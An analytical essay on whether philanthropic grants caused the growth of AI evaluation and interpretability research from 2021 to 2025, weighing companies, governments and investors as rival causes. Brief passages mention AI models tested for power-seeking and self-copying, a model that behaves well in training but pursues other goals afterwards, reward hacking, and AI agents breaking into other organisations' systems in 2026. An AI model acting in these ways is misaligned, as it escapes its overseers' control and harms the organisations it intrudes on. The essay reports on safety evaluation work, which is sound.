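# How philanthropic funding shaped AI evaluations and interpretability research, 2021 to 2025

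## The two research areas, their funders and the question of cause

AI safety research is the technical study of how to stop AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behavior their makers did not intend. Two branches of it grew fast between 2021 and 2025. Researchers in one, evaluations, test AI models for dangerous abilities, and those in the other, interpretability, try to explain how a model arrives at its answers. AI companies and governments paid for some of this work, and a small group of philanthropic funders paid for much of the work outside the companies. It is an open question whether the philanthropic money caused the growth or funded growth that would have happened anyway.

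### Testing models and looking inside them

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping with a cyberattack or acting autonomously for long periods. Beth Barnes, then at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit in Berkeley, was building an early one in 2022. According to *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, a 2022 overview by Thomas and Eli, Barnes simulated situations in which a language model (a program trained to produce text) tries to gain power, and collected them into a dataset. She was working towards an automatic procedure that would estimate how far a model was from being dangerous, and come close to the estimate an ideal human judge would reach. A company could then check a model before scaling it up. The test concerned only ability, so a model that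 could carry out a plan to gain power would count as dangerous even if it was well behaved.

People in the field disagreed about whether this was useful. Thomas thought there was about a 70% chance that AI abilities would jump too quickly for such tests to help, and that even with a good test, someone would still have to persuade companies to slow down when the result was bad. Eli was more enthusiastic, mostly because careful testing might show how much current models understood about their own situation, and because vivid examples might win over sceptical machine-learning researchers.

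Two years later the tests had become more specific and much better funded. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, reported that Open Philanthropy had spent roughly $25 million on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) for AI agents. The US and UK governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using some of these benchmarks to test whether models could help with cyberattacks or with creating a pandemic.

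Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations. It exists because nobody writes the rules a neural network follows. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called parameters, until the outputs are good, but nobody knows how the resulting network produces them. "Mechanistic" interpretability tries to reverse-engineer those numbers piece by piece. Chris Olah pioneered this approach, which Thomas and Eli liken to decompiling a program. He looks for "circuits", small connected parts of the network that do an identifiable job, and works out what each does.

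Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI completed one such analysis in early 2021. They studied the part of an image-recognition network that detects curves, which has about 50,000 parameters, and described in ordinary English how it built curves out of simpler shapes. They then set the parameters of a replacement by hand from this description, and it behaved roughly like the original, which was a very strong check on their explanation. It was unclear whether the method would work on large language models. A single neuron in a network often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret, and Thomas expected this difficulty to grow with the size of the model.

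### Who did the work in 2021, and who could pay for it

In 2021 no organisation was dedicated to dangerous-capability evaluation. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a count of organisations and their staff, lists three evaluations organisations: METR, which grew out of Barnes's project, Apollo Research, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. All three date from 2023. Earlier work consisted of scattered papers. In 2021 Ben Buchanan and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy think tank, tested GPT-3's ability to write propaganda, which was a dangerous-capability evaluation, though not called one. Other researchers tested models for more ordinary faults, such as repeating popular misconceptions.

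Interpretability had more of a head start, most of it inside companies. Olah left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and went on to Anthropic, an AI company that former colleagues of his founded in 2021. Of the ten organisations that *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists under interpretability, only Anthropic existed in 2021. Redwood Research, a non-profit that opened the same year, worked on interpretability among other things, and some university groups also published on it. Thomas and Eli put Anthropic's technical staff in 2022 at about 35, with a question mark, and Redwood's researchers at 12 to 15. Those figures cover every subject the two organisations worked on, so it is unlikely that more than a few dozen people there were working on interpretability in 2021.

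By September 2025 the same count has 100 full-time staff under evaluations and 122 under interpretability (totals added up from its list). Half of the evaluation staff worked for the UK government and a third of the interpretability staff for Anthropic. These headcounts are less reliable than the founding dates. Each organisation gets a single label, so all 40 of Anthropic's safety researchers are counted under interpretability, whatever they work on. The compiler found organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, estimated staff numbers from their websites, and listed one group in another category twice. An academic who works on technical safety objected in the comments that the method measures employment at organisations that call themselves "AI safety" organisations and misses many people in universities.

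In 2021, a researcher who wanted to do this work outside a company could apply for an ordinary academic grant or approach one of three philanthropic funders. A fourth philanthropic funder appeared in 2022.

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, advises on and makes grants, mainly with money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* describes it as probably the largest funder of AI safety in the world and puts its median AI safety grant at about $257,000.

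The Survival and Flourishing Fund has made grants since 2019, mostly with money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its median AI safety grant is $100,000.

The Long-Term Future Fund, founded in 2017, is part of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money. It makes small grants, with a median of $25,000, often to individuals who want to retrain or do independent research.

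The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with money from the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and closed that November when the exchange went bankrupt. By August it had committed an estimated $32 million to AI safety, though grantees may not have received all of it.

About 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022 came from Open Philanthropy, so adding up the two funders' grants can count the same money twice. A large AI budget also didn't necessarily mean a large budget for evaluations and interpretability. Open Philanthropy's biggest AI grants of 2021 went to the Georgetown think tank (about $47 million) and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley (over $11 million). Both organisations did some work related to the two areas, but neither specialised in them.

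### The claim and its rivals

Alexander Berger, the chief executive, made the case for philanthropy in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). He wrote that, beginning in 2015, "we jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security", and listed this among the organisation's five biggest wins. He also argued that early grants compound. When few philanthropists took the subject seriously, he said, Open Philanthropy funded training programmes and young research centres and left them free to explore, and some of them became important.

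His main example is MATS, a fellowship that trains AI safety researchers. Open Philanthropy made a first grant of $250,000 in 2019, when the future programme was a side project of some students at Stanford. The first MATS cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. It now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each, and says that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. (Berger discloses that his wife joined its staff in December.)

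The claim covers eleven years and the whole field of AI safety, but the work it identifies as field-defining is in alignment (making models pursue the goals people intend), control (containing models that might not) and governance (rules and institutions). Evaluations and interpretability do not appear by name. Someone could therefore accept that Open Philanthropy started AI safety as an organised field and still doubt that it contributed much to the growth of either area after 2021.

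One reason for doubt is that researchers seem to have moved first. Olah developed circuits as a company employee. Barnes was building her test at a centre whose founder, Paul Christiano, had come from OpenAI with his own research agenda. Berger himself, writing a year before the "jumpstarted" letter, said that Open Philanthropy had committed roughly $50 million to technical safety research in 2024, a rate he called "too slow" in retrospect, and that it was now "playing catchup". He said this was because the organisation had trouble hiring senior people, and because disappointment with its earlier technical grants had made it late to notice how better AI models were raising the value of such research. His account suggests a funder following a field. It does not quite contradict the later letter, because a funder can start something in 2015 and fall behind it by 2024, but the two statements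 support different accounts of the years that matter here.

The other rival account credits companies and governments. Companies built the models that made both kinds of research possible and urgent, and they employed many of the researchers. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that the safety teams of four AI companies would have cost about $32 million a year to run as non-profits (range $19 million to $54 million). In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, while Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on all AI safety work that year.

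The accounts overlap. Coefficient Giving points out that MATS alumni make up a meaningful portion of the safety staff at some of the largest companies and government institutes, which would mean that philanthropic money contributed to the work those employers now pay for. The companies also influenced philanthropy. Berger says that progress in AI, for which the companies were largely responsible, made technical safety research worth more of his funding.

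Disinterested witnesses are also scarce. Thomas wrote most of the 2022 overview while he was a fellow at MATS, and the 2025 headcount draws on data from one of the people who run MATS. People who know a small field well enough to judge its main funder have often taken that funder's money or may want to. Their accounts are still useful, but dates, budgets and staff lists should count for more than anyone's recollection of who made what possible.

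### Four things money can do

Funding can affect a research area in different ways, and "caused" is too blunt a word to distinguish them. Money can create an area, meaning that nobody would have done the work without it. Berger of Coefficient Giving describes cases like this, writing that for many of its best grants, across all its causes, the funder first had to recruit a founder or in effect incubate an organisation because there was nothing yet to fund.

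Funding can also have the more modest effect of speeding up research that would have appeared anyway, but later or on a smaller scale. This effect disappears over time, since the research would eventually have caught up without the funding, but it may still be very valuable. For example, a test of whether models can help with bioweapons is far more useful the year before they can than the year after.

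Funding can also move researchers from one topic to another. When a funder publishes a request for proposals, a public call that names the research it wants, a doctoral student who would have studied some other property of neural networks may write an interpretability proposal instead. In that case, counting only interpretability papers overstates the grant's benefit, because it leaves out the papers the student would have written on the other topic.

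Finally, money can follow the people, ideas and early results, and pay for growth that was already under way. A late grant can still speed up the next stage. Open Philanthropy's technical safety giving rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to the 2026 letter. Berger's explanation was that the field had been short of useful research directions and was now short of funding and talent. If he is right, the money followed the ideas and sped up the work.

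The same funder can do all four to different grantees in the same year. You can't tell from the order of events which one a grant did, because a funder with good judgment will often pay for something shortly before it takes off, even if it would have taken off anyway.

### Counterfactuals, and an aunt who pays for piano lessons

When a philanthropic grant pays for AI evaluations or interpretability research and the research succeeds, we can't tell from the grant alone how much of the success it caused. The researchers' skill and effort also contributed, and they might have done some of the same work without the grant.

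The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without her: the same girl, the same year, no aunt. Say that her parents would have paid for 15 lessons themselves. *Additionality* is the part of the outcome that would not have happened without the aunt's money. If L₁ is the number of lessons with her money and L₀ the number without it, then

additionality = L₁ − L₀ = 40 − 15 = 25 lessons.

The receipts show 40 lessons, but only 25 were extra. The other 15 reflect *crowding out*, which is one source of money replacing another. Once the aunt paid, the parents spent their own money on something else. L₀, the number of lessons the niece would have had without the aunt, is hard to estimate because nobody observes it. The extra lessons also may not have caused the prize, since the niece might have won after 15. In that case, the money added practice but didn't change the result.

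The aunt also chose the one of her four nieces who could already play tunes by ear. Comparing the prize-winner with her three sisters therefore overstates the effect of the lessons, since the girl would probably have played better than them anyway. This is the *selection effect*, the error of crediting a grant with success that the funder had foreseen when choosing whom to fund.

The public record shows who paid what, but not how much funding a gift added. For example, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a $20 million programme of AI safety research for 2023 and 2024, and *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* notes that $5 million of it came from Open Philanthropy. The gift added $5 million if the NSF would otherwise have run a $15 million programme, nothing if it would have found the full $20 million elsewhere, and $20 million if it would not have run the programme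 at all.

Berger's letter contains an answer to the worry about selection. He writes that many of the grantees that later mattered most did not look that way at the start. A funder cannot have picked winners that it failed to recognise. This is a fair point about MATS, which in 2019 was a few students with an idea for a summer programme. But he chose the example in 2026, from a decade of grants, knowing how it had turned out. Finding out whether early money tends to produce such results would require following every small, speculative grant from the same period, and the applicants Open Philanthropy turned down.

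## Company laboratories, governments and investors as rival causes

Judging what grants added requires estimating how fast evaluations and interpretability research would have grown without them. AI companies and governments paid for a good deal of both, and investors put far more money into Anthropic than any philanthropist gave to AI safety. Much of the growth would probably have happened even if Open Philanthropy had never made an AI grant. Some of it might not have, because the companies and governments often relied on people and tests that philanthropists had supported.

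### Interpretability from Google to Anthropic

Chris Olah's first outside money came from a philanthropist, the investor Peter Thiel, whose Thiel Fellowship pays young people to pursue their own projects instead of a degree. In *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, the notes to a 2021 interview, Olah recalls that the fellowship gave him $100,000 and says it won over adults who had not supported him before. But the fellowship had nothing to do with AI safety, and from then on companies paid for his research. According to 80,000 Hours, the careers charity that interviewed him, he worked at Google Brain, then OpenAI, then Anthropic. At Google Brain he helped create DeepDream, a program that exaggerates whatever patterns a network detects in a picture, and at OpenAI he reverse-engineered image models.

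The Circuits articles date from Olah's years at OpenAI. He and his colleagues published the first, *Zoom In*, in March 2020. They studied InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, and explained its neurons in terms of the neurons that feed them. For example, one neuron responds to wheels and another to cars, and the connection between them is positive only at the bottom of the image, because that is where cars have wheels.

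By October 2021 researchers had explained about 30% of InceptionV1's neurons in this way, according to *Interpretability*, part of Open Philanthropy's first call for alignment research (Bergal and Beckstead, 2021). Olah wrote the text, and the main results he cited came from the Circuits articles. So a company had paid for the method before Open Philanthropy offered anyone money to extend it.

Anthropic then moved the work from images to language. Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), describes this as a decision of the founders, of whom he was one, to make interpretability central to the new company. Three papers followed within two years:

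- *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (December 2021) took very small language models, of at most two layers, and showed how to split their computation into paths that a person can study one at a time. It also described "induction heads", components that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it.
- *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (March 2022) argued that these components account for much of a model's ability to pick up a pattern from the text in front of it. The evidence was strong for small models and mostly correlational for large ones.
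- *Toy Models of Superposition* (September 2022) explained why single neurons are so hard to read. A network can store more concepts than it has neurons by letting them overlap, and the paper reproduced this in networks small enough to analyse completely.

The last paper posed the problem that researchers later tried to solve with sparse autoencoders, small networks that separate the overlapping concepts. Amodei says Anthropic found that technique "in parallel with others". He warns that his history reflects what he saw at three companies, and he also has an interest in promoting his own. But the company work was published first, and the publication dates don't depend on his memory.

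The team that wrote these papers had 17 members in April 2024, according to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). It had hired 10 people during 2023 and more since. If nobody left, it had at most seven members at the start of 2023. The same post estimated that there were "perhaps 50" full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability worldwide, which would make Anthropic's share about a third. That estimate is a guess in a recruitment notice, and it leaves out most of the students and fellows whom philanthropists were paying, but it is the best figure from inside the field for that date.

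Google DeepMind also did its own interpretability research. In November 2021, Tom McGrath and colleagues published *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, which tracked when a chess-playing network learned concepts that human players use. In 2023, DeepMind researchers released Tracr, a tool that converts a readable program into the parameters of a network built like a language model, so that researchers can check an interpretability method against a known answer. The same year, others at DeepMind traced how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, picks the letter of the right answer in a multiple-choice test. Neel Nanda, who had worked under Olah at Anthropic, took over DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team in 2023. These papers show when the work happened but not how many people did it.

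Companies also had commercial reasons to pay for interpretability. Amodei points out that some lenders can't use AI for mortgage decisions because the law requires an explanation, and he says Anthropic will try to turn interpretability into a "unique advantage" over its competitors. He wrote this in 2025, so it doesn't show the founders' motives in 2021, but it does mean that by the end of the period a large company could justify an interpretability team on commercial grounds alone.

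### Why companies began testing for danger

Before releasing a model, a company wants to know how it could embarrass or harm people, and the first company tests mostly looked for this. In February 2022 DeepMind researchers used one language model to write provocative questions for another, and collected tens of thousands of offensive replies. That August Anthropic published nearly 39,000 attempts by hired testers to get harmful answers from its models. Both are examples of red-teaming, named after the military practice of having your own side play the enemy. Red-teaming overlaps with dangerous-capability evaluation, but a model that gives offensive replies may not be able to help anyone build a weapon.

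OpenAI and a non-profit, ARC, worked together to test GPT-4 before its release. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In between, it asked more than 50 outside experts, in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk, to look for dangerous uses. It also gave Beth Barnes's group at ARC early access to test whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without help. The group found that the versions it tried could not. Both organisations could claim credit for this result, since it required OpenAI to provide the model and the occasion for testing it, and ARC to provide the test of autonomy.

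The same mixture appears in *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, a May 2023 paper by Toby Shevlane of DeepMind and colleagues. It argued that before training or releasing a powerful model, a developer should test whether the model has abilities that could cause extreme harm, such as attacking computer systems or manipulating people, and whether it is inclined to use them. DeepMind led the paper, and the co-authors included OpenAI and Anthropic staff, but some of its ideas came from outside the companies. Paul Christiano of ARC and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank that Open Philanthropy supported, were also co-authors. ARC had taken philanthropic money too, including $1.25 million from the FTX Future Fund.

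Soon afterwards the companies wrote testing into their own rules. In September 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to testing for dangerous abilities at every fourfold increase in the effective computing power behind a model, and at least every three months. Effective computing power counts better algorithms as well as more chips. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed that December, with tests at every doubling of effective computing power. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework followed in May 2024. The same month, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish similar frameworks. METR, the successor to Barnes's group, had helped develop the idea.

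These policies are voluntary, and a company can rewrite its own, but they changed the demand for evaluations. Companies could previously choose when to test a model. Now each new model created a need for tests, and old tests became less useful as models learned to pass them. DeepMind published its own set of evaluations in March 2024, covering persuasion, cyberattacks and self-copying, among other things. The web page of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team lists 38 posts, compared with 35 for the company's interpretability team.

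Demand has kept growing since. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to place outside assessors in its laboratories, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. The company had come under heavy political pressure after its AI agents broke into other organisations' systems that summer. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks OpenAI chose good assessors but gave them less than the employee-level access its chief executive had promised. Apollo, for instance, gets a team of six inside the company for four months.

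No funder arranged any of this, and it would be odd to credit a grant with OpenAI's sudden interest. But OpenAI could only hire evaluators who already existed, and we can't tell from the surge in demand in 2026 who would have been available if nobody had funded METR and Apollo in 2023.

### The government institutes

The British government's £100 million taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI initially reported more than 30 technical staff and now reports over 100, about twice the number listed for it under evaluations in the 2025 headcount of the field. Some of the difference will be later hiring, and some will be staff who work on other things, since the institute also studies safeguards and alignment.

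AISI's influence comes only partly from its money. It says it has "priority access to top models", which a government can ask for but a charity mostly can't. In 2024 it also released Inspect, free software for writing and running evaluations, which lowered the cost of this research for everyone, including philanthropic grantees. By then it had become difficult to separate a grant's contribution to a new benchmark's success from that of the tools.

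The institute also funds outside researchers. It opened a £5 million challenge fund in March 2025, and by February 2026 its Alignment Project had chosen 60 projects, backed by £27 million from the government and a coalition of partners. Researchers who would once have had to apply to Open Philanthropy or the Long-Term Future Fund could now apply to the government.

The institute's budget is still rising, and in October 2026 ministers promised another £120 million. According to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, the announcement came amid alarm about AI-assisted hacking, two days after governments and companies shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. techUK's *Budget Bytes* mentions another influence, a request to the government for more institute funding from techUK itself, which represents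 technology companies.

The American counterpart was smaller. The Biden administration announced a US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, inside the federal standards agency, and Congress allotted it up to $10 million for 2024. The institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and that November it published a joint evaluation of an Anthropic model with the British institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

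Philanthropy helped to staff the institutes to some extent. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI but had earlier worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Christiano left ARC to become head of AI safety at the American institute in April 2024. The British taskforce's first progress report, in September 2023, named Barnes's group among its partners. Governments had money, access and a political reason to act, but many of the people who knew how to test a model for dangerous abilities had learned to do so at organisations that philanthropists funded. This contribution was real but modest. Without philanthropy, a British government that wanted an institute after the release of ChatGPT could still have hired from companies and universities, as it mostly did. The institute might have taken longer to produce good tests, but I see no reason to think that it would not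 exist.

### Shares in Anthropic

The first money for Anthropic's work came from people who were worried about AI. Jaan Tallinn, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main donor, led the first investment round of $124 million in May 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, took part. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, led a second round of $580 million in April 2022.

Most of that second round was FTX money. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, a December 2022 news item citing a New York Times count, says that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations. Anthropic received $500 million of this, leaving about $30 million for all the others. The $530 million is therefore mostly a single purchase of shares, which makes it a poor measure of support for AI research. After FTX went bankrupt, the people winding it up sold those shares in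 2024 for about $1.3 billion.

Whether such investments count as philanthropic steering determines whether Anthropic's interpretability team should be attributed to philanthropy or to a rival cause. This matters because, by the company's own estimate, that team was a third of the field in April 2024.

There is a decent argument for counting these share purchases. Tallinn and Moskovitz were two of the main donors to AI safety, and they backed a company that had no product and whose founders said its purpose was safety. If they hadn't bought shares, Olah and his colleagues might have spent 2021 looking for money or for another employer, and the language-model papers might have come later. Donors can pursue a result by buying shares as well as by making grants, so on this view, leaving the shares out would understate what safety-minded donors did.

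On the other hand, a share is a claim on future profits, and FTX's creditors gained a lot from its shares in Anthropic. The investment also wasn't tied to a research topic. 80,000 Hours described the young Anthropic as a company that developed safety techniques "alongside scaling of large ML models", and training large models is expensive. An interpretability team of seven would have been a fifth of its roughly 35 technical staff in 2022, and probably a smaller part of the spending. FTX had little say over the rest because its shares carried no voting rights, as CNBC reported when they were sold.

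Other investors were also available, at least by 2023. Google invested about $300 million around the start of that year, and the venture firm Spark Capital led a $450 million round in May. It is less clear that anyone else would have invested $500 million in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. The founders had built some of OpenAI's best-known models and could surely have raised some money, but perhaps less, or from investors less patient with basic research.

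The first round more closely resembles philanthropy, because it helped a safety-minded company to exist. Even so, it does not seem to have steered the company toward interpretability. Olah had been working on the subject for years, and Amodei says that the founders chose to make it central. Nothing suggests that an investor asked them to. The investments probably made the work faster and larger without changing its direction, and they should not be included in a total of grants for interpretability.

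### Venture capital finds interpretability

Ordinary investors arrived late. Goodfire, a San Francisco company that sells tools for looking inside AI models and changing them, raised $50 million in April 2025, less than a year after its founding. Menlo Ventures led the round and Anthropic took part, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. In February 2026, Goodfire announced in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* that it had raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Rebecca Torrence of Bloomberg put its total funding at $209 million.

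Goodfire alone has thus raised more than the $157 million that Open Philanthropy gave to technical safety research of every kind in 2025. Investors may be willing to put in even more. In November 2026 The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作*, a Chinese summary of the report, the two sides reached no deal, and Goodfire's managers saw more value in staying independent and selling to several AI developers. The report relies on unnamed sources, and an unsuccessful offer is weak evidence of a company's value.

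According to the same summary, Anthropic invested $1 million, or 2% of the 2025 round. Amodei had written that Anthropic was "investing in interpretability startups", which is true but suggests a larger investment.

Goodfire's staff came largely from company laboratories. Its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, worked on the AlphaZero chess paper. Nick Cammarata, who analysed curve detectors at OpenAI, now works at Goodfire, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that his research particularly interested OpenAI's chief executive during the talks. Investors also have their own ideas about what interpretability is for. Goodfire advertises a language model that makes half as many factual errors after training with its methods, and a new class of markers for Alzheimer's disease that it found by studying a biological model. Safety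 is among its stated aims, but customers will influence which problems it works on.

These sums, though large, explain little of the growth before 2025. Goodfire had received only about $59 million by the end of that year, nearly all of it from April onwards, when Anthropic's team had already been publishing for more than three years. Venture capital matters more for judging grants made now, because a funder who supports an interpretability group in 2026 has to ask whether an investor would have funded it instead.

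### The growth a grant has to beat

Suppose a university group has four interpretability researchers when it wins a grant and eight a year later. That looks like a success for the funder. But Anthropic's team went from at most seven people at the start of 2023 to 17 in April 2024, if nobody left, which is roughly a doubling every year. At that rate the university group would have reached eight without the grant, and the grant's additionality would be

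8 − (4 × 2) = 0 researchers.

If the group had grown to ten, the same sum would credit the grant with two.

Anthropic's growth is a harsh standard because the company was raising hundreds of millions of dollars. A university department without a grant would probably have grown much more slowly, so similar university groups that received no grant would be a better comparison. Some of the people Anthropic hired had also trained with philanthropic funding, so subtracting the company's growth removes part of the effect being measured. Hiring can also make a grant look less effective by shrinking the grantee's group. If a company recruits two of the group's researchers, the group is smaller but the field has lost nobody.

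For evaluations, there isn't even a steady earlier trend to subtract when estimating the effect of philanthropic funding. The field had almost no dedicated staff before 2023, and then within a few months GPT-4 came out, Anthropic adopted its testing policy and Britain opened an institute. Open Philanthropy launched its call for AI benchmarks in November 2023, the same month the institute opened. More papers on dangerous capabilities appeared in 2024, which is consistent with the call having worked very well, but the increase probably would have happened without it. Showing that the call made a difference would require evidence that its grantees produced more than comparable researchers who saw the same models and headlines but did not get the money.

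## Open Philanthropy's calls for alignment research in 2021 and 2025

Open Philanthropy issued two open calls for proposals on alignment research in general, in October 2021 and early 2025. Both included interpretability. In 2021 the funder wanted more of the work that Chris Olah had pioneered, but in 2025 it wanted evidence that such work was useful. It mostly sought proposals for tests of dangerous capabilities through separate calls.

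### How the 2021 call came about

In August 2021 Open Philanthropy posted a draft of its call for alignment research on the Alignment Forum, a website where safety researchers discuss technical work, and asked for comments. It was open to changing almost anything but was unlikely to add or remove research directions at that stage. When a reader asked whether a broader call might follow, Open Philanthropy replied that this one was an experiment and that nobody yet knew if there would be more.

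The draft, Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* (2021), offered up to $750,000 over two years and had a deadline of 1 December. In the final version, Open Philanthropy raised the limit to $1 million and moved the deadline to 10 January 2022, then extended it by a week. People in universities, in companies and working alone could all apply, in one of four directions:

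- **Measuring and forecasting risks.** This covered faults such as reward hacking, where a model finds an unintended way to score well, and abilities that emerge unexpectedly as models grow.
- **Techniques for enhancing human feedback.** People train models partly by rating their answers, which stops working when a task is too hard for people to judge.
- **Interpretability.** Open Philanthropy wanted mechanistic work in particular, and above all work that might scale to larger models.
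- **Truthful and honest AI.** A truthful model avoids saying false things, and an honest one reports what it believes.

Asya Bergal and Nick Beckstead ran the 2021 call, but they relied on researchers for much of the technical content. Its index, *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* (abergal, 2021), lists Jacob Steinhardt as a co-author of the section on measuring risks and Owain Evans as a co-author of the section on truthfulness. Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, co-wrote the section on feedback. Olah wrote the interpretability section, but Bergal and Beckstead left his name out of the index because they didn't want to commit him to answering comments.

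Applicants had to describe their project in two to five pages and explain how it would help prevent AI systems from taking power from people, or avoid one of the failures that might lead to that. Open Philanthropy promised to examine that explanation critically. A computer-vision researcher who had never thought about AI takeover now had a reason to consider it, but could also write about it only to get funding. The wording of proposals is therefore weak evidence that the call changed anyone's research.

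### What Olah asked for

Testing can miss faults that nobody thought to test for, and it can miss a model that behaves well in training but pursues other goals afterwards. Programmers find unforeseen faults in ordinary software partly by reading the code, and Olah wanted auditors to be able to read neural networks in a similar way.

He gave the example of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. Researchers who looked inside it found neurons for religion, mental health, pregnancy and several other personal attributes. One neuron for Asian culture made the model more likely to choose the phrase "I feel pressured". Most research on bias at the time focused on a few categories such as race and gender, so a standard test might have missed these problems.

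Olah preferred a rigorous account of a small part of a network to a loose account of all of it. Methods had to work on widely used networks and be able to reveal algorithms that nobody had predicted. They also had to be able to explain a whole network given enough human labour, which ruled out methods whose required effort grew exponentially with the network's size.

His long-term goal was for someone to understand one modern network completely, and he suggested three ways to check that they had:

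1. Take the explanation of every neuron in one layer as given, and show that the connections then produce the neurons described in the next layer. Repeat this through the whole network.
2. Explain every parameter, ideally well enough to predict its value before looking.
3. Rebuild the network by hand from the explanation, without consulting the original.

Olah thought that researchers had roughly passed all three for the curve-detecting circuit in InceptionV1. But that circuit is tiny compared with a modern language model, so he also asked for ways to simplify the analysis. For example, many neurons in the early layers of an image network are rotated copies of one another, and recognising this symmetry can simplify a circuit by a factor of up to 50.

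Olah was also worried about neurons that respond to several unrelated things. An auditor can recognise a bias if a "female" neuron excites a "nurse" neuron and inhibits a "doctor" neuron, but it is hard to know what to conclude if a "wheel/female/tree" neuron excites a "car/nurse/waterfall" neuron. Olah asked whether researchers could "unfold" a network into a larger one without such neurons, and whether sparser activations would help.

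These questions come close to the idea behind sparse autoencoders, which became popular two years later. The similarity is not good evidence that the call led to them, because Olah was describing a problem that his own team was about to work on. Anthropic published *Toy Models of Superposition*, on the same problem and with Olah as an author, only 11 months after the call. Outsiders could still learn from the call what one of the best-informed people in the subject would do next, which they could otherwise have learned only from his papers or by knowing him.

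One response to the August draft illustrates how the prospect of funding can prompt someone to write down an idea they already had. The reader told Open Philanthropy that the draft connected to something they had been thinking about for a while, and that they had written a rough page and a half about it that morning.

### Paul Christiano's change of mind

Paul Christiano, the founder of ARC, had not worked on interpretability. He commented on Bergal and Beckstead's post that he was "very excited" about this kind of research, especially when it focused on small parts of models without worrying much about scale. He wrote in longer notes that he was significantly more optimistic about mechanistic interpretability than he had been four years earlier, and gave Olah much of the credit.

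When Nick Cammarata and colleagues switched off the curve detectors in InceptionV1, accuracy fell by 3.3%, and their hand-written replacement recovered about half of the loss. Christiano thought this was the right kind of test, but that the team could have got a much cleaner result with more work. He recommended completing the work as a first project for newcomers. A few years earlier, he would have worried more that nobody would appreciate such laborious research.

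Christiano was a sympathetic source, since he and Olah had both been technical advisers to Open Philanthropy on an earlier grant. Still, he had changed his mind before Open Philanthropy paid out any grants from the call, and the work he admired came from a company. If other alignment researchers had become more favorable to interpretability for the same reason, some of them would have moved into it without a grant.

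### Who got the money

Open Philanthropy made the awards in April 2022 and has since revised the list of recipients. The first version, *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (Open Philanthropy, 2022), lists a total of about $14.5 million. Open Philanthropy raised the figure to $15.7 million in March 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, has a third version under the same title (2022), which lists $16.6 million after an update in May 2025.

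| Version | Total | Interpretability recipients |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $14,459,002 | Bau, Belilovsky, Fong, Grosse, MacDiarmid, Wang |
| March 2024 | $15,700,072 | Bau, Belilovsky, Fong, Ganguli, Grosse |
| May 2025 | $16,604,737 | Bau, Belilovsky, Fong, Ganguli, Grosse, Belinkov |

The first revision added professors Surya Ganguli, Daniel Kang and David Krueger to the list. It also dropped four people listed without an institution, including Monte MacDiarmid and Kevin Wang. The $1.2 million increase is therefore probably not just the sum of three new grants. The people dropped did not necessarily lose their funding, because the word "include" in each version leaves room for unlisted recipients.

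These changes can mislead anyone comparing researchers before and after the award. All three versions date the grant to April 2022, but Ganguli does not appear in the first and Yonatan Belinkov appears only in the last. The two may have received their money much later than the official date, so papers that look like results of the grant could have come out before the money arrived.

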